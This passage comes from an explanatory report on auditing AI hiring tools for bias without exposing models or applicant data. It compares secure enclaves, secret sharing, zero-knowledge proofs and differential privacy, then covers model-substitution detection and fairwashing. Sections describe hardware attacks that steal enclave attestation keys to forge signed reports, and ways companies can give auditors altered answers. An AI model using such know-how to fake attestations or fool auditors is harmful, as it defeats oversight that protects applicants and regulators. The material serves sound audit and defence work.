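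Enclaves without a graphics chip cost far more to use. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on Amazon's cloud. The auditor sends encrypted test code and questions to an enclave, and the developer sends an encrypted model. The enclave runs the test in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area that keeps a malicious model or test from interfering with the rest of the software. The enclave then signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, code and questions. Anyone can read the statement in a public log, but the hashes don't reveal the model or the questions.

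Schnabl and colleagues tested the public model Llama 3.1, in its version with 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks: exam questions, summaries, and harmful requests. They used 500 prompts for each. The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so they compressed it. The table gives speeds and costs in *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a language model processes:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Exam accuracy |
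|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Same hourly price, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Graphics chip, full model, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Running the audit in the enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as using the same cores without one, mainly because it required renting a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues also report a cost 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but by their own prices that figure applies to ordinary processors without an enclave. With the enclave, the cost was about 48 times that of the graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens in the enclave would still cost less than $6, which is small for an audit, but it would take about 15 hours, compared with about 8 minutes on the graphics chip.

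The loss of accuracy is a bigger concern. The compressed model scored about the same with and without the enclave, and the small difference could be chance, which can move a score on 500 questions by a few percentage points. The full model scored higher, at 58.9%. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave can certify that a compressed model came from a particular full one, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. An auditor who tests the compressed model could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the full one.

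### Attacks on the hardware

Everything above depends on the keys staying inside the chip. In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from enclaves with a device placed between a computer's memory and the rest of the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to how the chips encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, which gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. A full fix requires new hardware.

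The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment for the TEE.fail attack cost less than $1,000. The researchers obtained secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, sometimes including the keys that sign attestations. SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue a fix.

Some attacks don't require access to the machine's hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracted the root secret from one generation of AMD server chips using only software.

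A stolen attestation key does more damage than a leak from one enclave, because whoever holds the key can sign false reports. A cheating party could extract the key from its own machine, run ordinary software that records everything, and present a signed report that the software is running in a secure enclave. The other party would check the signature, find it valid, and send its secrets.

These attacks change whom the users have to trust. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company couldn't betray its customers without the chip maker's help, and that it couldn't recover the data by physically inspecting the memory. The second claim is too strong, because TEE.fail had worked a year earlier against Intel's enclave technology, the type used in the Gemini pilots. Anyone with physical access to the hardware may not need the chip maker's help.

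*TEE Anchor* points out that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. But guards don't keep out the company that runs the data centre, and an ordinary attestation doesn't show where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure users that an enclave is running in a data centre. Until such a method is common, the parties should choose a cloud company that has no stake in the audit and confirm with it directly that the enclave is on one of its machines.

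Running the audit on chips from several makers offers only partial protection. Schnabl and colleagues note that people could then choose which attestation to believe, so a false result would be harder to pass off. But each enclave would hold its own copy of the model and the data, so breaking any one of them would expose both.

Despite these attacks, industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked enclaves for protecting AI systems fourth in importance among security priorities in Gekker, Steratore and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities* (2026). How much the attacks matter to an audit depends on what is in the enclave. A foreign intelligence service might tamper with a cloud company's servers to steal a frontier model's weights, but a vendor of hiring tools is much less likely to do so to learn the race of 200 applicants.

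### How employer B's audit could work

The 2024 and 2026 pilots protected models and test prompts, but neither involved deployment data or required matching records between organisations. Trask and colleagues mention a closer precedent in medicine, where MLCommons' MedPerf project tested encrypted medical imaging models inside a Google enclave. Park, Kim and Lim proposed using enclaves to audit the fairness of machine learning models in a 2022 paper cited in *Verifiable Fairness* (2023). *PrivFair* (2022) addresses the same deadlock as the hiring example, in which a company won't disclose its model and an investigator won't disclose sensitive data, but it uses cryptography instead of an enclave.

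Suppose that the vendor holds the scoring model, and that employer B holds the 200 applications, the cut-off score and the applicants' answers about their race. Both have labelled each applicant with the same random number. The audit could run as follows:

1. The auditor writes a short program and publishes its source code. The vendor and employer B test it on made-up applicants and approve it.
2. The auditor rents an enclave from a cloud company with no connection to either of them. All three check the attestation.
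3. The vendor uploads its model, with any hidden code restricted to approved functions. Employer B uploads the applications, the cut-off and, in a separate file, each applicant's group.
4. The program gives the model one application at a time and receives a score. It never gives the model the file of groups.
5. The program compares each score with the cut-off, looks up the applicant's group and adds up the passes. It finds that 20 of 100 passed in group X and 12 of 100 in group Y.
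6. It releases the impact ratio of 0.60, and the enclave shuts down and erases everything else.

Withholding each applicant's group from the model in step 4 protects the applicants and prevents a form of cheating. If the vendor's hidden code could read the groups, it could pass the same number of applicants from each one during the audit and produce a perfect ratio.

| Party | What it contributes | What it learns |
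|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model | The ratio |
| Employer B | Applications, groups and the cut-off | The ratio |
| Auditor | The program | The ratio |
| Cloud company | The machine | How much data arrived and how long the program ran |

Releasing only the ratio wouldn't satisfy New York's rules, which also require the selection rates and the number of applicants in each group. Adding these figures would often reveal little more. For example, anyone who knows that each group had 100 applicants and that 32 passed in total can work out from a ratio of 0.6 that 20 came from X and 12 from Y.

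Small groups and repeated runs need care here too. The program could withhold results for groups below an agreed size, but an enclave that erases everything keeps no record of earlier runs. The vendor and employer B would therefore have to keep their own record and approve a second run only for a good reason.

With the model inside the enclave, the program could also run tests that aren't possible by matching old scores. It could try other cut-offs and find, for instance, that a lower one would pass 40 applicants from X and 34 from Y, for a ratio of 0.85. Employer B could then consider whether it needed the higher cut-off. Several employers could also upload their records to the same enclave. In the earlier example of ten pooled employers, the program could release employer B's own ratio of 0.60 alongside the pooled 0.89 without any employer seeing another's records.

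A vendor with 300 customers in New York would also benefit, because it could review one program and approve the same hash 300 times instead of negotiating with 300 auditors.

### What could still go wrong

The result would be only as accurate as the records. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that trusted hardware can show that a particular program ran on particular data, but not that the data is true. Suppose employer B left out 30 rejected applicants from group Y. The program would find that 12 of the group's 70 remaining applicants passed, or 17%, and the ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.86.

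The program could catch this if the vendor also uploaded the random numbers of everyone it had scored, because 30 of those numbers would have no match in employer B's files. It couldn't catch false answers about race or fill in answers that applicants never gave. The attestation also wouldn't show that the vendor had uploaded the model it really uses, so that would need separate checks.

Auditors also find many errors by reading the data, and an enclave prevents them from doing so. An auditor who could see employer B's file might notice that someone had recorded every blank answer as "white". Inside an enclave, the program has to check for such problems, so the auditor must think of them in advance. At a minimum, the program should report the number of blank answers, duplicates and unmatched applicants, and how many people with blank answers passed.

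Even a flawless run wouldn't make the tool fair. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, makes this point about a similar design for scoring grant applications. In that design, the enclave scores each application as it arrives and signs a record linking the application, model, scoring criteria and score. An applicant can use the record to check that nobody changed the score afterwards, but not that the score was deserved. If a hiring tool kept such records, later auditors could match reliable scores with group records without rerunning the model.

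Employer B probably doesn't need an enclave for a yearly count of who passed. An auditor both sides trust could match the vendor's scores with the employer's group records, using the same random numbers and an ordinary contract. An enclave is more useful when the auditor has to run a secret model on confidential applications, when many employers pool their records, or when the two sides can't agree on anyone to trust.

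The enclave also can't help if the vendor refuses to take part. It would reduce a vendor's worry about exposing its model, but not its worry about liability, because the enclave would still release the ratio of 0.60.

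## Computing results from data that neither side reveals

Employer B and its vendor may not trust a chip maker any more than they trust each other. They can use cryptography to compute the impact ratio without a protected machine. In *secure multi-party computation*, the parties compute a joint result by exchanging messages that look like random numbers, without showing each other their inputs. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party prove a claim about secret data without revealing anything else. *Differential privacy* adds a measured amount of random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person.

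The task is still to match the vendor's list of who passed with employer B's records of race and sex.

### Matching applicants without swapping lists

If the two sides didn't label applicants with shared random numbers in advance, they have to match records by something like an email address. The vendor doesn't want to hand over its list, which may include other companies' applicants. *Private set intersection* finds the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the rest.

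One common method relies on secret powers. Software turns each email address into a number, and each side raises it to a power that only that side knows, keeping the remainder after division by a large prime. Suppose the prime is 23, an applicant's address becomes 3, the vendor's secret power is 5 and the employer's is 7:

- The vendor calculates 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 13, and sends 13 to the employer. The employer calculates 13⁷, which leaves 9.
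- The employer calculates 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves 2, and sends 2 to the vendor. The vendor calculates 2⁵ = 32, which also leaves 9.

Both get 9 because the order of the powers doesn't matter, so they know this applicant is on both lists. With a prime as small as 23, anyone could find the powers by trial and error, so real systems use much larger numbers.

In 2019, Google released Private Join and Compute, free software that extends this method. It outputs how many entries two lists share and the sum of a number attached to each shared entry. Employer B could enter its list of group Y applicants, and the vendor could enter everyone it scored, with a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a rejection. The output would be 100 matches and a sum of 12. A second run for group X would give 100 matches and a sum of 20. These four numbers are enough to calculate the ratio of 0.60.

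### Counting passes with secret sharing

*Secret sharing* splits a number into random pieces that reveal nothing about it on their own. For example, if everyone keeps only the last two digits of every result, 12 could be split into 57 and 55, which add up to 112. When several people each hold one piece of every number, they can each add up their own pieces, then combine their totals to get the sum of the original numbers.

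To count the passes in group Y, the two sides need a 1 for each applicant who both passed and belongs to group Y, and a 0 for everyone else. That is the vendor's entry multiplied by the employer's. For four applicants, the pieces might be:

| Applicant | Passed (vendor knows) | In group Y (employer knows) | Vendor's piece | Employer's piece | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
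| 1 | 1 | 1 | 71 | 30 | 01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 85 | 00 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 62 | 38 | 00 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 08 | 93 | 01 |
| Total | | | 56 | 46 | 02 |

The vendor announces 56, the employer announces 46, and both learn that two applicants from group Y passed. Neither learns which two.

The harder part is producing the pieces, since neither side can see the other's entry. An auditor can help by handing out random numbers beforehand. For applicant 1:

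1. The auditor picks 37 and 58, whose product ends in 46, and splits 46 into 80 and 66. The vendor gets 37 and 80, and the employer gets 58 and 66.
2. The vendor subtracts 37 from its entry of 1 and sends the result, −36, which counts as 64. The employer subtracts 58 from its own entry of 1 and sends 43.
3. The vendor multiplies its 37 by the 43 it received and adds 80. The answer is 1,671, so its piece is 71.
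4. The employer multiplies the 64 it received by its entry of 1 and adds 66. The answer is 130, so its piece is 30.

The side that receives the 64 or the 43 learns nothing from it, because each number was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. The auditor sees neither number. But if the employer gave the 64 to the auditor, the auditor could add back 37 and learn that applicant 1 had passed. More elaborate cryptography can take the auditor's place here.

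Division is slow in this kind of computation. If the two sides wanted to know only whether employer B met the four-fifths rule, they could compare 5 × 12 with 4 × 20 instead of dividing, since the groups are the same size. Employer B doesn't meet the rule, because 60 is less than 80.

### Fairness checks and the Boston pay study

Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, applied secret sharing to fairness checks. In their design, applicants split their answers about race or sex, sending one piece to the company that built the model and the other to a regulator. The company and the regulator then run the check together, while the company keeps its model secret. On five public datasets of 512 to 65,536 people, the check took between 0.25 and 0.83 seconds on a laptop, not counting some preparation.

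In hiring, this arrangement has the advantage that no employer would need to hold a file of applicants' race. Applicants who distrust the employer might then be more willing to state their race, which would reduce the number of missing records.

The speed is less impressive because the models were simple and the check measured how closely a model's raw score, before any cut-off, varied with group membership, rather than the impact ratio. A model could do well on that measure and still have a poor ratio at a high cut-off. Kilbertus and colleagues also assume that the company and the regulator follow the steps and don't collude. If the two combined their pieces, they would have everyone's race.

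Stopping participants from breaking the rules costs more. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training a small image network with this protection could require 5 petabytes of messages and $450,000 in network fees. Counting passes among 200 applicants is a tiny job by comparison, so employer B could probably afford the protection. The vendor could still enter false results, though, because the protection only forces it to follow the steps.

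The Boston Women's Workforce Council used secret sharing to collect pay data from employers and measure the local gender wage gap. Employers entered pay totals by sex, race and type of job on a web page built by Boston University researchers. The page split each total into pieces before it left the employer's computer, so nobody else saw any single employer's figures. The council's 2017 report covered 114 employers and about 167,000 employees.

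The Boston study shows that ordinary staff at many organisations can use the technique. But their task was easier than employer B's because each employer already held both pay and sex for its own staff, so the software only had to add totals, without matching anyone's records. The result was a pooled figure, which suits a study of a whole city but not an audit of one employer.

### Proving that a secret model passes a test

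A zero-knowledge proof is useful when one party can do the calculation but others have no reason to believe the answer. The vendor first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the model without revealing it. It then runs the model, announces the result, and publishes a proof that the committed model produced it.

The proof can be short because software rewrites the whole calculation as polynomials, which are formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* values of x, so a check at one random value will almost certainly expose a false one. With a degree of one million and 2²⁵⁵ possible values, a false polynomial would pass the check less than once in 10⁷⁰ attempts. Further masking hides the model's weights from the checker.

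Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZKAudit, a system in which a company commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data and weights and get a proof with the answer. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds, but proving a single training step on one image took up to 328 seconds. A demographic disparity audit cost $108, or about 10 cents an image. The images were photographs of flowers, so the test shows what such an audit costs to compute, but not how well it would work on people. ZKAudit hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect manipulated data.

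*FairProof* (2024) offers a narrower proof that covers one person at a time. It guarantees that the model's decision would stay the same if the person's sex were different and their other details changed by no more than a distance stated in the proof. Each proof took minutes to produce and seconds to check, for networks with two hidden layers of only a few neurons each.

Running a model inside a proof is slow. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by calculating an upper limit on the gap between two groups' average outputs. The calculation uses the model's weights and a few summary figures, such as each group's average for each input. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. The researchers estimate that an earlier method would need four days for a model with 62,000.

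*FairZK* also works when different parties hold the model and the data, because employer B could supply averages instead of applicants' files. But an upper limit may be well above the real gap, and a limit on average scores doesn't show how many people pass at employer B's cut-off.

The test closest to a bias audit used real mortgage applications from 2022. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) proved how often a simple four-input approval model accepted white and nonwhite applicants. They had to split 32,768 applications into 32 batches because larger sums overflowed and gave wildly wrong answers. Each batch took about 4 seconds, for a total of roughly two minutes, and the computed gap in approval rates was within 0.003 of the true gap.

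In their earlier attempts, a sample of 1,024 applications gave a gap of 0.146 when the true figure was 0.091, although the proof mechanism had worked correctly. They then found placeholder codes among the real values, and cleaning the data lowered the true gap from 0.091 to 0.065. A valid proof would have been possible with either version of the data, so an auditor also has to agree on how to prepare the data.

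*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score on those texts. This score could be a difference between two groups.

| Work | Largest model | Time to prove | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | Up to 328 seconds per training step | Training, then any agreed calculation |
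| *FairProof* | About 130 parameters | Minutes per person | One person's result |
| Zhang and colleagues | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | An upper limit on the gap in average scores |
| Uddin and colleagues | Formula with four inputs | About 2 minutes for 32,768 people | Counts for each group |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds per 512 tokens (estimated) | The model's score on the auditor's texts |

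The last figure is the sum of timings for the parts of a proof, measured separately on made-up numbers, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer. The figure is also for a copy of the model with rounded weights. If the figure is accurate, proving the scores of 200 short résumés one at a time would take about seven hours on one graphics chip, which is acceptable for a yearly audit.

Proofs for frontier models are much further from being practical. In April 2026, Bicakci judged that proofs require too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters, and in August Allen and colleagues described the tools for language models as early-stage. If the trend that Liang and colleagues measured continues, committing to a model with a trillion parameters would take about 36 hours, but this would be needed only once per model.

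Long inputs are a worse obstacle. One step of the attention mechanism took more than half of the proving time for models with about a billion parameters, and the time for that step grows with the square of the text's length. Proving that step alone would take more than a week for a text of 100,000 tokens, which an AI agent can easily produce.

For employer B, a bigger problem than speed is that whoever makes the proof usually has to see everything it covers. The bank in *ZK-SR117* holds both the model and the records of applicants' race, and the auditor in *zkLLMPoT* sends its test texts to the developer. To prove the ratio in the same way, a vendor would need employer B's race records, which the audit was meant to keep from the vendor. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore better for checking a vendor's own claims than for combining two parties' data.

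### Adding noise, and what it does to small groups

Hiding the inputs doesn't stop the published result from revealing something about a person, as when two counts differ by a single applicant. Differential privacy limits this risk. For any possible result, and any two datasets that differ by one person:

P(result with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the person)

The *privacy budget*, ε, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of a result. With a budget of 1, including someone's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. For a single count, software usually enforces this limit by adding random noise with a scale of 1/ε.

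A selection rate requires two counts for each group, the number of applicants and the number selected. Splitting a budget of 1 between them leaves 0.5 for each, so the noise has a scale of 2. A count will then be off by at least three about 22% of the time. The effect on the City of New York's illustrative audit depends on the size of the group:

| Group | Selected | True ratio | Ratio if the selected count is 3 too low | Ratio if it is 3 too high |
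|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 170 of 390 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Native American applicants | 18 of 41 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Native American women | 7 of 17 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 1.13 |

The noise hardly matters for Black applicants, but for Native American applicants it could move the ratio from above four-fifths to well below it, or almost hide a real disparity.

The calculation also understates the error. Each applicant appears in the city's results by sex, by race and by the two combined, so a total privacy budget of 1 has to cover six counts. The scale of the noise rises to 6, and errors of three or more occur about 61% of the time.

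However, chance already makes results for small groups unreliable. If a tool selects 44% of Native American applicants in the long run, the number it selects out of 41 will typically vary by about three from one batch to the next. Noise with a scale of 2 adds an error of about the same size. Auditors know how much noise they added and can publish the margin of error, which they can't do for missing or hand-picked records. For very small groups, it is better to combine several years of data or to let a trusted auditor see the exact figures and keep them private.

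### Estimating race from names and addresses

None of these methods helps if the employer never recorded applicants' race. A common fallback is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose that half of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and that a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The method then gives an 80% probability that the applicant is Black.

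Many people's probabilities fall below any such threshold. In 2014 the economists Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane tested BISG on mortgage applicants, whose race lenders record. When they required a probability of at least 80%, the method correctly identified fewer than a quarter of the Black applicants. A lenders' trade group that opposed regulators' use of BISG paid for the study, but the result is plausible because many Black Americans have common surnames and live in mixed areas.

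An auditor who knows the error rates can sometimes correct for them. In the earlier example, wrong guesses for a quarter of each group at employer B produced apparent pass rates of 18% and 14%. If x and y are the true rates, then:

0.75x + 0.25y = 0.18 and 0.25x + 0.75y = 0.14

Solving the equations gives the true rates of 20% and 12%, and the ratio returns to 0.60. The correction doubles any chance error in the gap between the groups. It also works only if wrong guesses are unrelated to who passed. That is doubtful for BISG, because Black applicants from mostly white neighbourhoods may have different schooling or work histories from those the method identifies easily.

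LinkedIn researchers described a system in 2024 that combines several of these techniques to measure whether its products work equally well for members of different races. It starts with BISG estimates and improves them with survey answers from a small share of members who stated their race. Two-party computation keeps individual estimates hidden, and differential privacy adds noise to the totals. This design is sensible for a company with millions of users, because its groups are large enough that the noise has little effect on the results. It is less suitable for Employer B, which has only 200 applicants and cannot use inferred race in New York's bias audits.

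### Choosing a method

Only private matching and secret sharing solve employer B's basic problem of joining two parties' records without revealing them. The parties could also add noise if the ratio will be published, or a proof if outsiders want to check the calculation.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose evidence others may want to recheck, and enclaves when the parties are willing to trust the hardware. Speed is one reason to choose enclaves, which Schnabl and colleagues consider orders of magnitude faster than proofs.

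| Method | Trust required | Main cost | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private matching and secret sharing | The parties follow the steps, and any helper doesn't collude | Specialist set-up; seconds of computing for simple counts | The agreed counts or ratio | In real use for pay data; suitable for small hiring audits |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography is sound and the data is genuine | Minutes for small models, hours or more for language models | The proved result, and often the model's architecture | Practical for simple models, experimental for language models |
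| Differential privacy | Whoever adds the noise does it correctly | Accuracy, especially for small groups | Approximate results | Ready for large groups |
| Race estimated from names and addresses | The estimates are equally good for people who passed and people who didn't | Misclassified people | A guess about each person, unless combined with another method | Widely available, but banned in New York's audits |
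| Secure enclave | The chip maker, and whoever can touch the machine | A small slowdown on suitable chips | The agreed result | Pilots with real models |

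## Checking that the audited model and data are the ones in use

Secure enclaves, secret sharing and zero-knowledge proofs all calculate correctly from whatever the parties put in. If the vendor uploads a fairer model than the one it sells, or employer B leaves out some of the people it rejected, the ratio will still be wrong.

| What goes wrong | Example at employer B | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
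| The auditor gets a different model | The vendor supplies this year's version, but last year's scored the applicants | Old applications get new scores when the auditor reruns them |
| Someone alters the answers | The auditor's account passes four extra people from group Y | Ordinary users get different answers to the same inputs |
| Records are missing | The file omits 30 rejected applicants | The employer received more applications than the file contains |
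| The system changes later | The employer raises its cut-off a month after the audit | A log of changes, or regular retesting |

Any of these can happen without dishonesty, and the checks are the same either way. For example, an engineer may export the wrong file, or the vendor may have deleted the old version.

### Tying the result to a version

The simplest way to check the model is to compare hashes, or file fingerprints. The auditor publishes the hash of the model it tested, and the vendor logs the hash of the model that produces each score in actual use. But a dishonest vendor could log the audited model's hash while running a different model. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the cut-off and other settings, which need separate hashes. Harmless changes also alter the hash, so a mismatch doesn't mean that the results would differ.

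A zero-knowledge proof ties a result to a committed model, but customers may be using another one. Schnabl and colleagues address this by running the service in an enclave, which loads a model only if its hash matches the audited model's. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. This would also catch an engineer deploying the wrong version by mistake. But the company has to run its everyday service in enclaves, instead of just one test a year.

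Hiring tools that always give the same file the same score allow an easier check. The auditor picks 100 past applications at random, runs them through the supplied model, and compares the results with the scores the employer received at the time. If a different version had produced 5% of all past scores, and those scores differed from the supplied model's, the chance that the sample would include none of them would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%. The auditor should take the old scores from the employer's copies, because the vendor could edit its own.

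### Do services run the models they advertise?

Language models usually word their answers differently each time, so an auditor has to compare many answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this by sending the same prompts to a commercial service and to a trusted copy of the model. They counted the positions at which two answers to a prompt had the same word or character, and calculated:

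distance = average match within the trusted set + average match within the service's set − 2 × average match between the sets

If answers match at 12 positions on average within each set, but at only 9 between the sets, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. For identical models, it should be close to zero. To test whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often a distance at least that large appears.

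In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 *endpoints* (each a model offered by a particular service) for Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than $1. A service may have compressed the model to save money or set it up incorrectly, so the differences don't prove fraud.

Unofficial resellers of closed models did worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such resellers used in 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular resellers and compared the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three matched the right model but much less closely than the official service did. At two resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small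 open-weight model.

When the researchers tested the method on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. Errors at that rate are very unlikely to explain 11 mismatches out of 24. Some individual matches are still doubtful. For example, one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. The findings also cover only three popular resellers, which can't represent the whole market.

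Passing the test is weak evidence that a service is sound. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for the official service.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that uses questions about obscure facts that a model answers the same way every time, even when it is wrong. Repeated mistakes are useful because other models are less likely to make the same ones. The test caught all 155 substitutions in a controlled trial and raised no false alarms on 16 honest endpoints. In the field, it found 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms inconsistent with the official model. Once the questions were ready, an audit cost about $0.67, even for GPT-6 Astra.

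A service that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that measures how improbable each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. The test adjusts for harmless settings, which tend to shift all the answers together, and then counts the remaining outliers. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, it detected substitution of 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. But in one case, where the substitute was an older release of the same model, it never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. The test also requires the advertised model's weights.

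Services could make these checks much tighter by cooperating. Language models use random numbers to choose words, and *DiFR* (2025) explains that if the auditor knows the starting number, or seed, an honest service's answers can vary only a little. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also suggests using secure hardware, because a substituted model is difficult to detect from its answers alone.

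Even an honest vendor of a hiring tool may not know which model scored the applicants if it buys access to someone else's language model through a reseller.

### Altered answers and fairwashing

*Fairwashing* means making an unfair system look fair, for instance by giving an auditor different answers from those that everyone else gets. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated the minimum number of answers a company would have to change:

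changes ≥ (true gap − allowed gap) × number of people in the smaller group

In an audit of two groups of 200 people, hiding a gap of 0.01 takes two changes. At employer B, four changes would raise the ratio from 0.60 to 0.80, because 16 people from group Y would pass instead of 12.

Godinot and colleagues cite a real case of a company tailoring results to a regulator. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, then repeatedly run the same searches and deleted the ads that came up.

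An auditor can't detect fairwashing from the company's answers alone if those answers could have come from a fair model. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that sending more queries doesn't help, so the auditor needs evidence that the company doesn't control.

An auditor can check for manipulated answers by comparing the company's answers with a second source, such as what ordinary users see. The two sources don't have to match perfectly. In a simulation with census data, the auditor linked the two sources by guessing people's gender from their names, with 94.2% accuracy. Cross-checking 127 of 750 queries gave a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation. The auditor has to estimate the matching error rate independently, or the company could pass off altered answers as matching errors. In hiring,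 the second source could be the results that applicants or employers received at the time.

The auditor can also test the model on a private set of cases whose correct answers the auditor already knows. Altered answers will often be wrong, so too many errors suggest manipulation. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove that a public set gives no protection, because the company can choose answers that look both fair and accurate on it. Even with a private set, companies in their simulations could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Using up to 5,000 cases eliminated the problem only for an easy task, recognising whether someone in a photograph was smiling. The method is less promising for hiring, where there is often no agreed answer about who should pass.

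Known answers are more useful if they record what the tool really did. If a company changes m of n answers, and the auditor already knows the true output for k of them, the chance of catching at least one change is about:

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

If the company changes four of 200 answers, an auditor who knows 10 of the true outputs has an 18% chance of detecting the tampering, and one who knows 50 has a 64% chance. This assumes the company can't tell which outputs the auditor knows.

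Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the company which of its answers the auditor checks. The company answers a large set of queries and commits to the answers. The auditor then looks up a random subset using *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method that conceals which entries someone reads. The company therefore has to make the whole set look fair, with a margin in case the auditor draws an unfavourable sample. In their calculations, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but the chance stayed very low when one group made up only 8% of the data, even with 50 known answers. The calculations assume the company changes enough answers to pass, but not the fewest possible, so a company willing to take more risk could change fewer and be harder to catch.

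Deeper access to the model can help too. It made the difference in Goyal and colleagues' experiment with swapped answers.

### Records that never reach the audit

Cryptography can't prove that a dataset is complete, because a missing record leaves no trace in the calculation. In the earlier enclave example, leaving out 30 rejected applicants could raise employer B's ratio from 0.60 to 0.86. An employer could publish a hash of each day's list of applications, which would reveal later changes to the list but not an application that someone left off that day.

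The auditor can also supply false data. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that proofs show an auditor calculated correctly but don't show that the auditor's inputs were the model's real answers. This matters in places like New York, where the audited company can choose and pay its auditor.

Statistical tests can catch a badly skewed sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a regulator that draws many random samples from a company's full dataset and checks whether the company's own sample differs from the full dataset more than random samples usually do. The regulator needs the full dataset for this, and small distortions can still look like chance. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants from group Y, of whom 120 passed, and submits 100 of them, of whom 16 passed. A random sample of 100 would include at least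 16 passes about 13% of the time.

Having the auditor draw the sample is safer. The employer provides a numbered list of all applications, and the auditor picks from it with a random number generator. The list could be incomplete, so the auditor should also check that a random sample of applications from the employer's inbox appears on the list, as the investigators who checked OpenAI's transcripts did.

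Comparing totals takes even less work. If employer B's website sent 200 confirmation emails and the audit file has 170 applicants, the employer should explain each of the 30 missing records. Some may be duplicates or people who withdrew. The best totals come from someone with no stake in the result, such as a job board or an email provider. The vendor's total is less reliable because the vendor and the employer both benefit from a good ratio.

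Surprise requests make it harder to tidy the records beforehand. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues note that regulators currently have to warn companies before an audit, but the warning needn't specify the day or the records. On a few random days, an auditor could ask for all the records that arrived the day before, keep copies, and compare them with the final audit file.

Penalties matter because no check catches everything. A named executive could sign a statement that the records are complete and that the model is the one in use. This takes almost no effort, and it makes a deliberate omission harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. It will deter people only if someone sometimes checks and the law or the contract punishes false statements.

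### Changes after the audit

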